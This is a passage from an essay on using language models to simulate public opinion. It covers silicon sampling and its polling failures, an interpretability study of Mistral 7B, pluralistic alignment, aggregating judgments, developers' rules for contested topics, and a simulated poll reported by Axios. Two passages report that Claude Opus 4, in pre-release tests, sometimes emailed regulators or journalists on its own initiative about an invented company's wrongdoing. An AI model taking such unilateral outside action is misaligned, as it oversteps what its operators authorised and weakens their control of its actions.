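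Some researchers have had more success using language models to predict the results of experiments than to reproduce polls. Recht can't see why anyone would treat silicon samples as measurements of opinion, but he calls language models "excellent" for prediction. He points to new work by the economist Eva Vivalt, in which models predicted the outcomes of trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy. His reading list also includes a *Nature* article on predicting social science experiments.

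These successes needn't conflict with the polling failures. An experiment usually measures the difference between two groups that received different treatment. If a model overestimates support for a policy by ten points in both groups, the errors cancel and the predicted effect can still be right. A poll measures the level of support, so the error remains. A model may therefore be more useful for predicting which of two messages will persuade more voters than for estimating how many voters already agree.

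### Looking inside the model

All of this evidence concerns a model's answers. When the answers are poor, the model may lack information about groups, or it may have the information but not use it. Robbani, an independent researcher, looked inside Mistral 7B, a small open model, to try to tell which was the case.

He took 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29 or Asian Hindus. For every pair of groups defined by the same kinds of attribute, he measured how far apart their real answers to Pew surveys were. He then gave the model a short description of each group and measured how far apart the resulting patterns of internal activity were. If the model arranges groups according to their opinions, pairs that disagree a lot in surveys should also have activity patterns that are far apart.

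Robbani made this comparison at 1,089 places in the network. Most were attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Searching that many places will turn up some good matches by luck. When he shuffled the groups' labels, the best head often still reached a correlation of about 0.3. He therefore chose the best head using part of the data and scored it on the rest.

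The correlation was still between 0.59 and 0.63 for groups defined by age and party, but only 0.21 to 0.32 for groups defined by race and religion, where it also changed a lot with the wording of the description. Most of the match remained after a correction for similar words having similar representations, so that similarity doesn't fully explain it, but the correction made the correlations for race and religion even weaker.

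So the model roughly represents which groups disagree with each other, at least for some kinds of group, but it made almost no use of this in its answers. When Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt, the model's predicted answers moved towards the new group's real answers by about 0.004, just over 1% of the total error of about 0.37. In one example, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but changing the persona moved the model's answers by only 1.7 points.

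Robbani also copied internal activity from one group's prompt into another's to see whether the answers would shift to match. They shifted most clearly for groups defined by race and ideology, where the map was among the poorest. For age and party, where the map was among the best, the effect was too weak to remain significant after statistical correction. A good map in the model evidently doesn't guarantee that the answers depend on it.

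A simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity came closer to the surveys than the model's own answers did, but an average of the other groups' real answers to the same question came closer still. For age and party, the error was 0.300 for the model's answers, 0.211 for the readout, and 0.133 for the average, which takes no account of who is answering. The item mean also beat the twins at predicting individuals' answers. The readout had mostly learned how people in general answer each question, and it hardly predicted which groups would score higher on any single question.

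One of Robbani's results bears on the near-unanimity in the Pew test. Robbani adjusted the temperature of Mistral 7B's answers to fit the surveys as well as possible, but the error for age and party only fell from 0.300 to 0.298, so overconfidence was a very small part of that model's problem. However, Mistral 7B had only been pre-trained. If post-training causes assistants' overconfidence, the adjustment might help them more.

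Robbani's study has other limits. He replicated the map in a second family of small models but ran the copying experiments only on Mistral 7B. He read answers from the probabilities of the option letters, and a model that wrote freely might use the identity more. His personas had two attributes each, whereas the Pew twins had dozens. A version of Mistral trained to follow instructions responded slightly more, by 3.9% of its error, but this is still very little.

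Large assistants respond far more than this on at least some questions. Among the people Claude Opus 4.6 simulated, 88% of Republicans and 7% or 8% of Democrats approved of Trump, so it was certainly using the profiles. If anything, its problem with groups was the opposite of Mistral's. Outsiders can't inspect Claude's internal activity as Robbani inspected Mistral's, but they could repeat the simplest part of his experiment by changing one line of a twin's profile, such as its age or race, and comparing the change in its answers with the real difference between the two groups.

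## Giving many views in a single answer

An assistant asked about the minimum wage usually gives one answer of a few paragraphs, whereas a pollster can publish a table of percentages. Even a model that could predict public opinion perfectly would need a rule for what to include in that answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three aims that a developer could choose.

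An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable views. The Overton window is the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model takes whatever perspective the user requests and sticks to it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population would.

Suppose that 55% of a country's adults want a proposed rise in the minimum wage, 25% oppose it, 15% want it with an exemption for small firms, and 5% would abolish the minimum wage. A user asks whether the wage should go up:

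| Aim | What she reads |
|---|---|
| Overton | The cases for the rise, against it and for the exemption, plus abolition if the developer thinks 5% is enough support |
| Steerable | Only the small employer's case, if that is what she asked for |
| Distributional | One view, which is the case for the rise in 55% of runs and the case for abolition in 5% |

If she asks the distributional model ten times, there is a 60% chance that she never sees the case for abolition ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The Overton answer includes the exemption every time, but doesn't show that far more people want the plain rise. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, partly to avoid false balance, though they note that models of the time were bad at this.

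Which views the answer includes depends on what counts as "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it, so a popular mistake will be included unless someone filters it out. The distributional aim also requires someone to choose a population, and there is no obvious choice for a general assistant with users in most countries.

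Sorensen and colleagues also measured how post-training affects the distributional aim. They gave models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and compared the models' answers with people's using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers divide identically and grows as they diverge. Post-training raised the distance from Americans' answers from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The distance between Americans' and Japanese people's answers was 0.26, so even before post-training, the models' answers were further from Americans' than Japanese people's were.

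*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) has a more favourable explanation for the loss of variety in longer answers. It argues that a post-trained model tends to put into one response information that the pre-trained model spreads over several, so some of the variety between runs has moved inside each answer. This can't explain the multiple-choice results, where each answer can give only one view, but it is a good reason not to judge an assistant's range only by how much its answers differ.

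### Three speakers who can't be merged

A user who gets several views will often want them reduced to one. This can go wrong even if the model reported every view correctly.

Take the union organiser, the small employer and an economist. Each of them judges two claims, and the proposed rise is a good idea only if both are true:

| | P: it would make low-paid families better off | Q: small firms can afford it | P and Q |
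|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employer | Yes | No | No |
| Economist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each person's views are consistent, a summary that follows the majority on every claim will state that the rise would help families, that small firms can afford it, and that these two claims are not both true.

Legal scholars already knew of this problem from courts with several judges. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it extends well beyond majority voting. They showed that no procedure can turn individual yes-or-no judgments on connected claims like these into a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it must also accept any consistent judgments people hold, give everybody equal weight, and treat every claim by the same rule.

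So anyone who merges the three speakers' views has to give something up. One respectable method is to decide P and Q separately by majority and then draw the conclusion, which favours the rise. Another is to count only the votes on "P and Q", which goes against it. A user who reads that "on balance, the panel supports the rise" can't tell which method the model used, or whether it used one at all.

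If each speaker were equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on P and Q, the contradiction would arise in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or about 9%. With a very large panel, the share would approach 25%. Real opinions aren't spread so evenly, so these figures only show that the contradiction needn't be rare.

An answer avoids this problem if it reports each speaker's full position. "The organiser accepts both claims, while the employer and the economist each reject the rise for a different reason" is short, consistent and more informative than the verdict. A related problem arises earlier, in training, because a reward model combines raters' preferences by something like a Borda count. In that case the user never sees the separate views and can't ask for them.

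### A panel written by one model

Karpathy's advice to ask for a group of experts keeps the positions separate. It can also tempt readers to treat agreement among three named experts as three pieces of evidence.

Suppose the question is whether the rise would reduce employment in small firms, and each expert has a 70% chance of being right. If three real experts reach their answers independently, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so when all three agree, they are right about 93% of the time.

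Now suppose that one model writes all three experts' answers. Half the time the experts repeat the model's own answer, which also has a 70% chance of being right, and otherwise they behave like independent experts. When all three agree, their answer has a 76% chance of being right, only slightly better than asking once. With more experts, agreement is even weaker evidence. A unanimous panel of ten would be right only 71% of the time, because ten independent experts would hardly ever all agree, so unanimity almost always means that they are repeating the model's answer.

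The figure of one half is invented, but there are good reasons to expect some sharing. The experts come from the same parameters and training text. If Marks and colleagues are right that the Assistant's traits may show up in every persona, the experts may share those traits too. In a single answer, the second expert's words also depend on the first expert's, which are already in the context. Running each expert in a separate conversation would remove only this last cause. Letting the experts talk for longer may not help either, because simulated debaters drift even without hearing an opponent.

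Experiments on panels have mostly used tasks with right answers. In 2023 Zhenhailong Wang and colleagues tested Solo Performance Prompting, in which one model generates several personas that work together on a task, such as solving a logic puzzle or writing a story that must include the answers to trivia questions. GPT-4 did better with the personas than without them, but GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model did not.

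Later comparisons were less favorable to related techniques in which several copies of a model discuss a problem. In 2024, *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* found that a single model with a strong prompt did almost as well as the best discussion method. Discussion did better only when the prompt contained no worked example. In 2025, *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks. The methods often failed to beat one model that reasoned step by step, or a majority vote over several of its answers, despite using more computing. Mixing different models in the same debate consistently helped.

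That last result fits the arithmetic, since different models should share fewer mistakes, but they still share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, another 2025 paper, compared more than 350 models and found that on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. I expect a second company's model to be a better check than a second persona, but much worse than an independent adviser.

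None of this measures what a panel adds on a question of values, where answers can't be scored as right or wrong. The panel may help there by raising a consideration the user had missed, and this doesn't depend much on whether the voices are independent.

Asking the model to judge between the views as well is riskier. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested language models in three roles on questions without a consensus. The models wrote balanced answers and could argue for opposing sides in a debate, but as judges they took sides. For instance, they favoured watching sport on television because it is convenient, and they tended to choose "no" in scientific debates with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. An answer that presents several views evenly may therefore still end with a conclusion that reflects the model's own leaning.

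### What developers ask of the Assistant

Most people never ask for a panel, so the default answer matters more. OpenAI (2025) publishes its rules for that answer in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, the assistant should fairly describe the significant views on a contested topic and give the strongest arguments for each. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should generally explain the context without taking a stance, but it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. It should also avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists. If a user asks for the case for one side, the assistant should generally write it.

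In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, this is an Overton default with steering on request. The rule on proportions is harder to classify. The assistant should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support", but a widely accepted view can have little evidence behind it, and the rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy avoids the problem by giving three sentences to the benefits and three to the drawbacks, then closing with a remark about balancing goals and values. It doesn't mention how many people or economists hold each view, or that someone might want to tax wealth instead of income.

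These rules are defaults that developers building on OpenAI's models can override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model gives that opinion as its own. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cites a commitment never to intentionally compromise objectivity through hidden system instructions. The same article describes the Model Spec as partly a target that current models don't fully meet. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions changes to the rules on contested topics.

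Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks for much the same behaviour. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on every side of a political divide. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. It should also be able to make the best case for a position in terms its holders would recognise and endorse, which is close to Caplan's ideological Turing test. Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

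The two companies differ on how the assistant should respond when a user asks for its own opinion. In one reply that OpenAI approves, the assistant says it has no opinions on affirmative action. Anthropic lets Claude decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public what the rules should be. Anthropic (2023) published a set of principles drawn from public input, one of which is to prefer the response that gives balanced information and "reflects all sides of a situation". Unlike the Model Spec, that principle includes nothing about proportion. OpenAI later had about 1,000 people in 19 countries review model behaviour in areas where values differ. It changed the Model Spec in response to some of their disagreements with it, but decided against other changes for the time being. About a third of the reviewers lived in the United States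 and all could read English, so they were a much narrower group than ChatGPT's users.

### Measuring even-handedness and range

Even-handedness and range sound alike, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of even-handedness that uses pairs of prompts. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of the Democratic position on health care, and the other for one in favour of the Republican position. Another language model then compares the two responses for depth, quality and willingness to help. Across 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97%, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 on 66%.

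Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the main grader and one of the models under test, so small differences near the top mean little. More basically, the test rewards equal treatment of two sides, so a model could pass with two equally thin essays, or without ever mentioning a position outside the two American parties. On a separate score for acknowledging opposing views, Opus 4.1 reached only 46% and Sonnet 4.5 28%. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a user who asks for a one-sided essay may not want the other side in it.

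OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some neutral and some politically charged. The test penalised answers that presented a political opinion as the model's own, covered only one side, or echoed the user's language in a more heated form, among other faults. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. That estimate covers all answers, including recipes and computer code, so it is weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles a question about the minimum wage.

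In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released a wider set of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*). OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, but attributes a small part of it to judging old models by recent rules.

Measuring the range of views in an answer requires a list of the views people hold. Sorensen and colleagues proposed surveying people, grouping their answers, and checking which groups a model's response covers. OvertonBench, by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, does this with 60 questions and about 1,200 Americans, who rate how well a response represents their own view. The score is the share of opinion groups that the response represents well. Eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, so their typical answers did not represent most groups well.

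*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that the same project found a moderate negative correlation between models' scores for range and political neutrality. The correlation doesn't establish a cause, but one possible explanation is that an answer can sound neutral by staying general, so neither the organiser nor the employer finds her reasons in it. A developer who trains only for neutrality may therefore get less range.

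Training only for range has the opposite risk. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that a model can appear more pluralistic just by generating more views, including ones that nobody supports. Suppose people hold four views on the wage. An answer that lists three of them covers 75%, and so does an answer that lists the same three plus five the model made up. Distinguishing the two answers requires a second score, the share of listed views that people actually hold, which is 100% for the shorter answer and 37.5% for the longer one. The review adds that any list of views depends on who proposed them and who judged them defensible.

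Another benchmark, PluralEval, takes its views from natural discussions among crowds. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes how the method breaks the discussions into single opinions, groups similar ones, and checks which groups a model's answer expresses. Scoring opinions separately raises another form of List and Pettit's problem. An answer can get full marks by including "it would help families", "it wouldn't help families", "firms can afford it" and "firms can't afford it", without showing that the employer accepts the first and the last. A test that scored combinations of opinions would be harder to build, but closer to what people think.

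Some developers train models to give a range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several perspectives by itself. It contrasts this with Modular Pluralism, an earlier system in which separate models, each adapted to a community, write text that another model summarises. The separate models may share fewer errors than personas written by one model, but summarising their text brings back the problem of merging views.

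### Starting from what people wrote

In all the methods described so far, a model supplies the views. Other systems first collect views from people, then use a model to find wording those people will accept.

The best known is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated vote based on these predictions chooses which one to show the group. The members then criticise it, and the system revises it in response.

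The experiments had 5,734 participants in all. People preferred the machine's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after using the system, whereas people who only read each other's opinions were not. Because of that control, we can be fairly confident that the drafting and criticism helped reduce division.

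A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, though, and the human mediators were participants assigned to the role, not professionals. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the study in Communications of the ACM, accepts its statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. People can endorse the same paragraph without having talked to each other. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well such systems perform, despite much speculation.

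The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a group can share. A short list of statements may represent a divided public more honestly, and *Generative Social Choice* (2023) shows how to choose that list fairly. Traditional voting methods pick from a fixed list of options, but a language model can write new ones that more people may endorse, as *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) points out. *Generative Social Choice* uses the model to predict how much a person would like any new statement, based on what that person has written, and to write a statement that a required number of people in a given set would like.

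The pilot collected free-text opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents and produced five statements, so each statement had to serve 20 people:

1. The system looks for the statement that would best satisfy 20 of the 100 people, judged by the least satisfied of those 20.
2. It adds that statement to the list and sets those 20 people aside.
3. It repeats the search among the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

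If the model's predictions and searches were perfect, no group of 20 people could name another statement that would give all of them a level of satisfaction that none of them got from their own statement on the list. In practice, this guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions about each person, and digital twins often get such predictions wrong. The human check at the end is therefore important. When the researchers asked people about the finished list, 84 out of 100 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by it.

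An earlier pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to their users also produced five statements. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) describes the pilot as having hundreds of participants and giving a faithful picture of American views on the subject.

Unlike an Overton answer, the list is proportional. In the wage example from the start of this section, the 55 supporters of the plain rise are enough for two statements of their own. The 15 people who want an exemption are too few to guarantee them one, and the 5 abolitionists may get only a statement written mainly for others. The Overton answer is better for learning every serious argument, and the proportional list is better for learning where the public stands.

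Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, fine-tuned language models to stand in for individual participants in a process for finding consensus, and concluded that this is feasible. They consider a model a good representative if the process reaches an equivalent outcome when the model takes the person's place. This standard is easier to meet than predicting what the person would say, because a representative can use different words, or even misjudge the person on some points, without changing the result.

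It is also a standard for the group's outcome, which one member seldom decides. If Ann's representative accepts a statement that Ann would have rejected, and it passes anyway on the other members' votes, the outcome is the same and the test records no error, so Ann would learn of the mistake only if somebody showed her the statement.

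## Whether a simulated view is a standpoint

If Ann's representative accepts a statement that she would reject, Ann can disown that acceptance because she can compare it with her own view. But it is unclear whether the acceptance was a prediction about Ann, a view held by the software, or merely text. The answer depends on what it takes to hold a view.

### Five marks of a view

Philosophers have no agreed test for whether someone holds a view, but five things cover most of what we expect. Someone with a view on the minimum wage gives much the same answer however we word the question. Her view mostly fits her other views, and she would reconsider it if she heard a good argument. She acts on it when it matters. It also comes from her experience, perhaps of living on the minimum wage or of paying it. People fall short on all five. Participants in Park and colleagues' study, for example, changed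 some of their survey answers within two weeks, so it would be unfair to demand perfect stability from a machine.

A persona prompted for one answer has hardly any view that could be stable, since a second run may produce a different organiser. Longer conversations don't necessarily make a persona's view stable either, as Jang and colleagues' simulated debaters often changed sides even without hearing an opponent. The Assistant is steadier on some questions because post-training narrows its answers. But Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that leading models' apparent cultural values shifted a great deal with the format of the question. The long record in a twin's prompt helps keep its views stable. At a temperature of zero, a twin will also repeat itself almost exactly, though this shows only that the same input gives the same output.

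Evidence on whether a model's views fit together is mixed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made models choose between many pairs of outcomes, and larger models' choices came closer to a single consistent ranking. This is evidence that the Assistant's views fit together, although a forced choice can produce a preference where an open question would not. Khan and colleagues found that a model's resemblance to a culture on some values didn't predict its resemblance on others. A persona's answers usually fit together within one conversation, as in Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions. Twins in the Pew test were also given their earlier answers. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes the results as internally consistent, but this means that the figures for separate groups average out to the overall figure, which would be possible even if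 every twin contradicted itself.

Responding to reasons is different from giving way. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged the answers that three assistants, all now old, gave to mathematical and medical questions. The assistants changed from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%. The second figure suggests that some of the corrections were also just compliance. Twins have a different problem. Their records stop on the day the developer compiled them, so if Beth changes her mind about road charges after talking to a patient, her twin will go on giving the old answer.

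A real organiser who wants a higher wage may have to lead a strike and lose pay. A simulated organiser faces no such consequences, and a twin that shares half its money with a stranger in an economic game gives up nothing. The Assistant, however, can now act, at least when a developer gives it the tools. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found that the model, if told to take initiative, would sometimes email regulators or journalists about serious wrongdoing in an invented company. The model did more than state a view, even if different instructions would have prevented it from acting.

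The last mark is a life behind the view. The Assistant has a history of sorts in its training and use, but it has never had to earn a living. A twin's record describes a life, but one that another person is still living. So a single persona answer has almost none of the five marks, the Assistant has some of them in part, and a twin's marks mostly come from the person it is modeled on.

### What standpoint theorists mean

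In standpoint theory, a tradition in feminist philosophy and sociology, a standpoint requires more than a view that comes from a person's social position and life. Sandra Harding's *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) distinguishes a standpoint from a perspective, which anyone has just by opening their eyes. People achieve a standpoint by struggling, usually together, against the arrangements that shape their lives, and by learning how those arrangements work in the process. A hospital cleaner who blames her low pay on her own lack of effort has a perspective. She might reach a standpoint after she and her colleagues compare payslips, ask who sets the rates, and see how management reacts.

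Patricia Hill Collins, a sociologist, developed the idea of a standpoint in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990). One of her examples is the Black women who worked as servants in white American households. They saw the families' private lives up close but knew they would never belong to the families, which gave them an unusual view of both worlds. Collins calls this position the "outsider within". In her account, Black women face common challenges but respond to them differently, and their shared standpoint includes the resulting tensions and disagreements.

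Collins also describes how a community can judge claims to knowledge. Lived experience counts for a lot, people test claims in dialogue, and speakers are personally accountable for what they say. She recalls her students discussing a Black male scholar's analysis of Black feminism. Before they would assess his argument, they wanted to know about his class background and his relationships with Black women. If they had asked a simulated scholar, the model would have supplied a biography that gave them no basis for deciding whether to trust him.

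A prompt such as "answer as a Black woman who cleans offices" gives the model a social position and asks it to deduce her views from that position. Harding and Collins both reject that deduction, because even for real cleaners the position only makes a standpoint possible. Studies of simulated groups also support the objection. Smith found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, as if a person's social position determined her opinions. Wang and colleagues found that models often described groups the way outsiders do.

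A defender could answer that the training text also contains achieved standpoints. Models have presumably learned from *Black Feminist Thought*, or at least from many people who quote it, and can explain its argument better than most readers. I think this is right, and it makes a model a good way to find out what Black feminists have written. But the standpoint is still the achievement of the Black feminists who worked it out. If an employer introduces a new app for assigning shifts, the cleaners have yet to work out what it does to them, and a model can only extrapolate from what people wrote about earlier arrangements.

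Harding's theory also gives outsiders a larger role than critics of simulation sometimes assume. She argues that men can do feminist work, though they must start their thinking from women's lives, so a speaker's identity doesn't settle the question. A researcher would be following her advice if they used a model to prepare better questions for real cleaners, but not if they used it instead of talking to them.

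The objection to simulated group members depends only on the claim that a person's position doesn't determine what she thinks. Standpoint theorists often make the much stronger claim that disadvantaged people have better knowledge of society, which many philosophers doubt, but the objection doesn't require it.

### The case for the characters

Shanahan and colleagues' account of role play lets us talk about simulated beliefs without taking on much philosophy. They consider a model whose training ended in 2021 and that still names France as the football world champions after Argentina has won the title. A well-informed helper in 2021 would have given this answer, so we can say that the character the model is playing believes it and leave open whether the model believes anything. By the same reasoning, the simulated organiser's belief that the wage should rise is much like Hamlet's belief that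 his uncle is a murderer.

Unlike Hamlet, a character played by an AI system can act outside the story, for example by sending an email. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a role-playing system tricks a user into sending real money, the user will take little comfort from hearing that it was only playing a part. When a character's words have effects outside the story, treating it as fiction no longer fully describes what is happening.

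Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, would go further. They think a belief is a state that evidence tends to produce and that combines with goals to produce action. Daniel Dennett, the philosopher whom Schwitzgebel and colleagues imitated with GPT-3, held a similar view. In *True Believers* (1981), he argued that a system is a believer if we can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively by treating it as one.

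Suppose a developer gives the simulated organiser a permanent memory, an email account and a year's work at a union branch. The organiser keeps its position on the wage when members phrase the question differently, drops an argument after a member refutes it, and spends its limited budget on the campaign. A functionalist would say that no further fact could show it lacks a view. It is hard to name such a fact without assuming that believers must be alive or conscious, which is the point in dispute.

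This seems to me a good argument that an AI system could hold views, but a poor defence of the answers people currently get from persona prompts, because those come from characters that last a few paragraphs and have few of the dispositions in question. The argument also supports a different conclusion from the one users of simulations need, since giving a simulation more of a life makes it less of a simulation of someone else. After its year at the branch, the software organiser would have a view that came from its own position, as a program that drafts letters and never gets tired. If that view counts as a standpoint, it is the program's and not a hospital porter's.

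The most practical reply is that a model only needs to state a view accurately, whether or not it holds that view. A biographer can state Churchill's view of India accurately without sharing it, and that doesn't make her book worthless.

The comparison with a biographer answers anyone who thinks a simulated view must be useless because nobody holds it. It doesn't answer the objection about standpoints, because the view is still Churchill's and the only question left is whether the report of it is accurate. To judge that, we need the kind of evidence we would ask of a biographer, who has letters and speeches that readers can check, signs her name, and usually writes "Churchill thought" rather than "I think". Somebody could check a twin of Ann against her record in the same way, although the item-mean findings suggest that current twins capture little that is specific to the people they simulate.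 A simulated "small employer" is a composite character with no original. It may be instructive, but there is no one whose view it could state faithfully.

### Authority to speak

Even among people, holding a view is separate from having the authority to speak for a group. The hospital organiser may have to present a demand she voted against, because the members elected her to present whatever the branch decides. Beth holds a firm view on road charges but has no authority to announce what nurses think.

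The philosopher Linda Alcoff's *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) examines whether speaking for others is ever valid, particularly when they are less privileged than the speaker. One of her examples closely resembles a persona prompt. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist, wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a book fair in 1988, Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books were making it harder for Native authors to be heard. Their objection didn't depend on finding errors in her books, and Cameron agreed to move over.

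Alcoff doesn't conclude that people should speak only for themselves. Her essay also describes a white man whose audience had come to hear him speak on the politics of postmodernism. He said he did not feel qualified to speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives and lectured on architecture instead, which disappointed his listeners, including many white women and members of oppressed minorities. An assistant that refused every request for another person's view would make the same retreat. Its refusal would keep the organiser's arguments from the user without helping any organiser be heard.

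Alcoff proposes instead that speakers examine their urge to speak, ask how their position affects what they say, accept responsibility for their words, and consider the likely effects. A language model can produce text on all four points. But if real cleaners lose a seat at a meeting because someone used the model's description of them, the person who decided to use it is responsible.

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) applies similar concerns to research. It reviews sixteen proposals for replacing human participants with AI, comprising thirteen papers or technical reports and three commercial products. Ten were in favour, five were mixed and one was critical. Fourteen mentioned speed, eight mentioned cost and eight mentioned increasing demographic diversity. Six cited protecting people from harmful studies, which Agnew and colleagues consider a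 serious reason despite their practical objections. They also accept that better models might overcome most of the technical faults.

Their deeper objection is that participation is supposed to give people some power. A participant can withhold her data, leave, complain or resist, and a simulated participant does none of this on her behalf. They therefore find it especially perverse to propose simulation as a remedy for the absence of racial minorities from research, since it leaves those people just as absent as before.

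This argument is strongest where participants shape the outcome, such as when disabled people help design a wheelchair. It is weaker for a ten-minute survey about shampoo, whose respondents have almost no power to lose. Agnew and colleagues say that a simulated participant will not report an unethical study to the authorities or the press. Claude Opus 4's emails show that a model sometimes might, but it would be acting on the Assistant's judgement rather than that of the people it was simulating.

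They have a separate argument about understanding. Imagine an alien appears in a laboratory and nudges the mouse, so that the computer records a 2 on a seven-point scale of preference between two websites. The researcher can't count this as a preference, because she has no reason to think the alien's movements mean what hers would. With human participants, she assumes she could trade places with them. A language model is less mysterious than the alien in one way, since it learned from human text and a researcher can test whether its 2s predict people's 2s. But the model's 2 would then be a forecast of a preference, and she would still need people to check it.

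Authority can also arise without anybody granting it. In *Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that a person becomes an informal representative when and because an audience treats her as one. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences article *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom the others treat as speaking for all Black people. Townsend and Lupin discuss people who remain spokespeople even while they protest against the role. If an audience can give authority to someone who openly refuses it, readers may also give it to a simulated opinion that carries a disclaimer.

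### A poll with no respondents

On 19 March 2026, the news site Axios published an interview with Olivia Walton, a philanthropist who was launching a maternal health campaign. The story cited new findings by a firm called Aaru that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, but Aaru had simulated those people. Axios later corrected the text of *Olivia Walton* (2026), which now calls Aaru "an AI simulation research firm" and ends with an editor's note about the change.

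The sponsor, the non-profit Heartland Forward, disclosed the method, but a hurried reader could easily have missed it. Its press release (Heartland Forward, 2026) announced "new national research" showing what Americans think, and near the end described a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), a summary of the results, gives figures to a tenth of a percentage point. It puts trust in physicians at 52.6% and in nurses at 52.1%, so the majority in the Axios story was narrow. According to a closing note, Aaru simulates thousands of individuals, an approach claimed to avoid bias and tired respondents.

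The same summary states that nearly 60% of respondents report that they or someone close to them had complications during pregnancy or childbirth. The press release presented this as a statement about what Americans report. Of all the figures in the release, this one shows most clearly what is missing when no people are surveyed, because a report of a complication is testimony. A simulated respondent has never been pregnant and has no friends or relatives who have, so it has no such experience to report, even though a model might estimate the rate well from medical statistics.

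Leif Weatherby and Ben Recht criticised the episode in a New York Times essay, which also appeared in The Straits Times as *It’s called ‘silicon sampling’ and it’s going to ruin public opinion polling*. They argue that polls exist to gather current opinion, not to make predictions. They call it "unequivocally false" to say, on the basis of an AI survey, that most people trust their doctors. "Unsupported" would be more accurate, since the claim may well be true.

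Part of their essay helps Aaru's defenders. Ordinary pollsters also adjust their results with statistical models, and when Nate Cohn of the New York Times gave five pollsters the same data in 2016, their results differed by up to five points. A defender could argue that every published percentage is a model's output. But adjustment changes how much weight each answer gets, and those answers came from people who could have refused to take part, whereas simulation generates the answers themselves.

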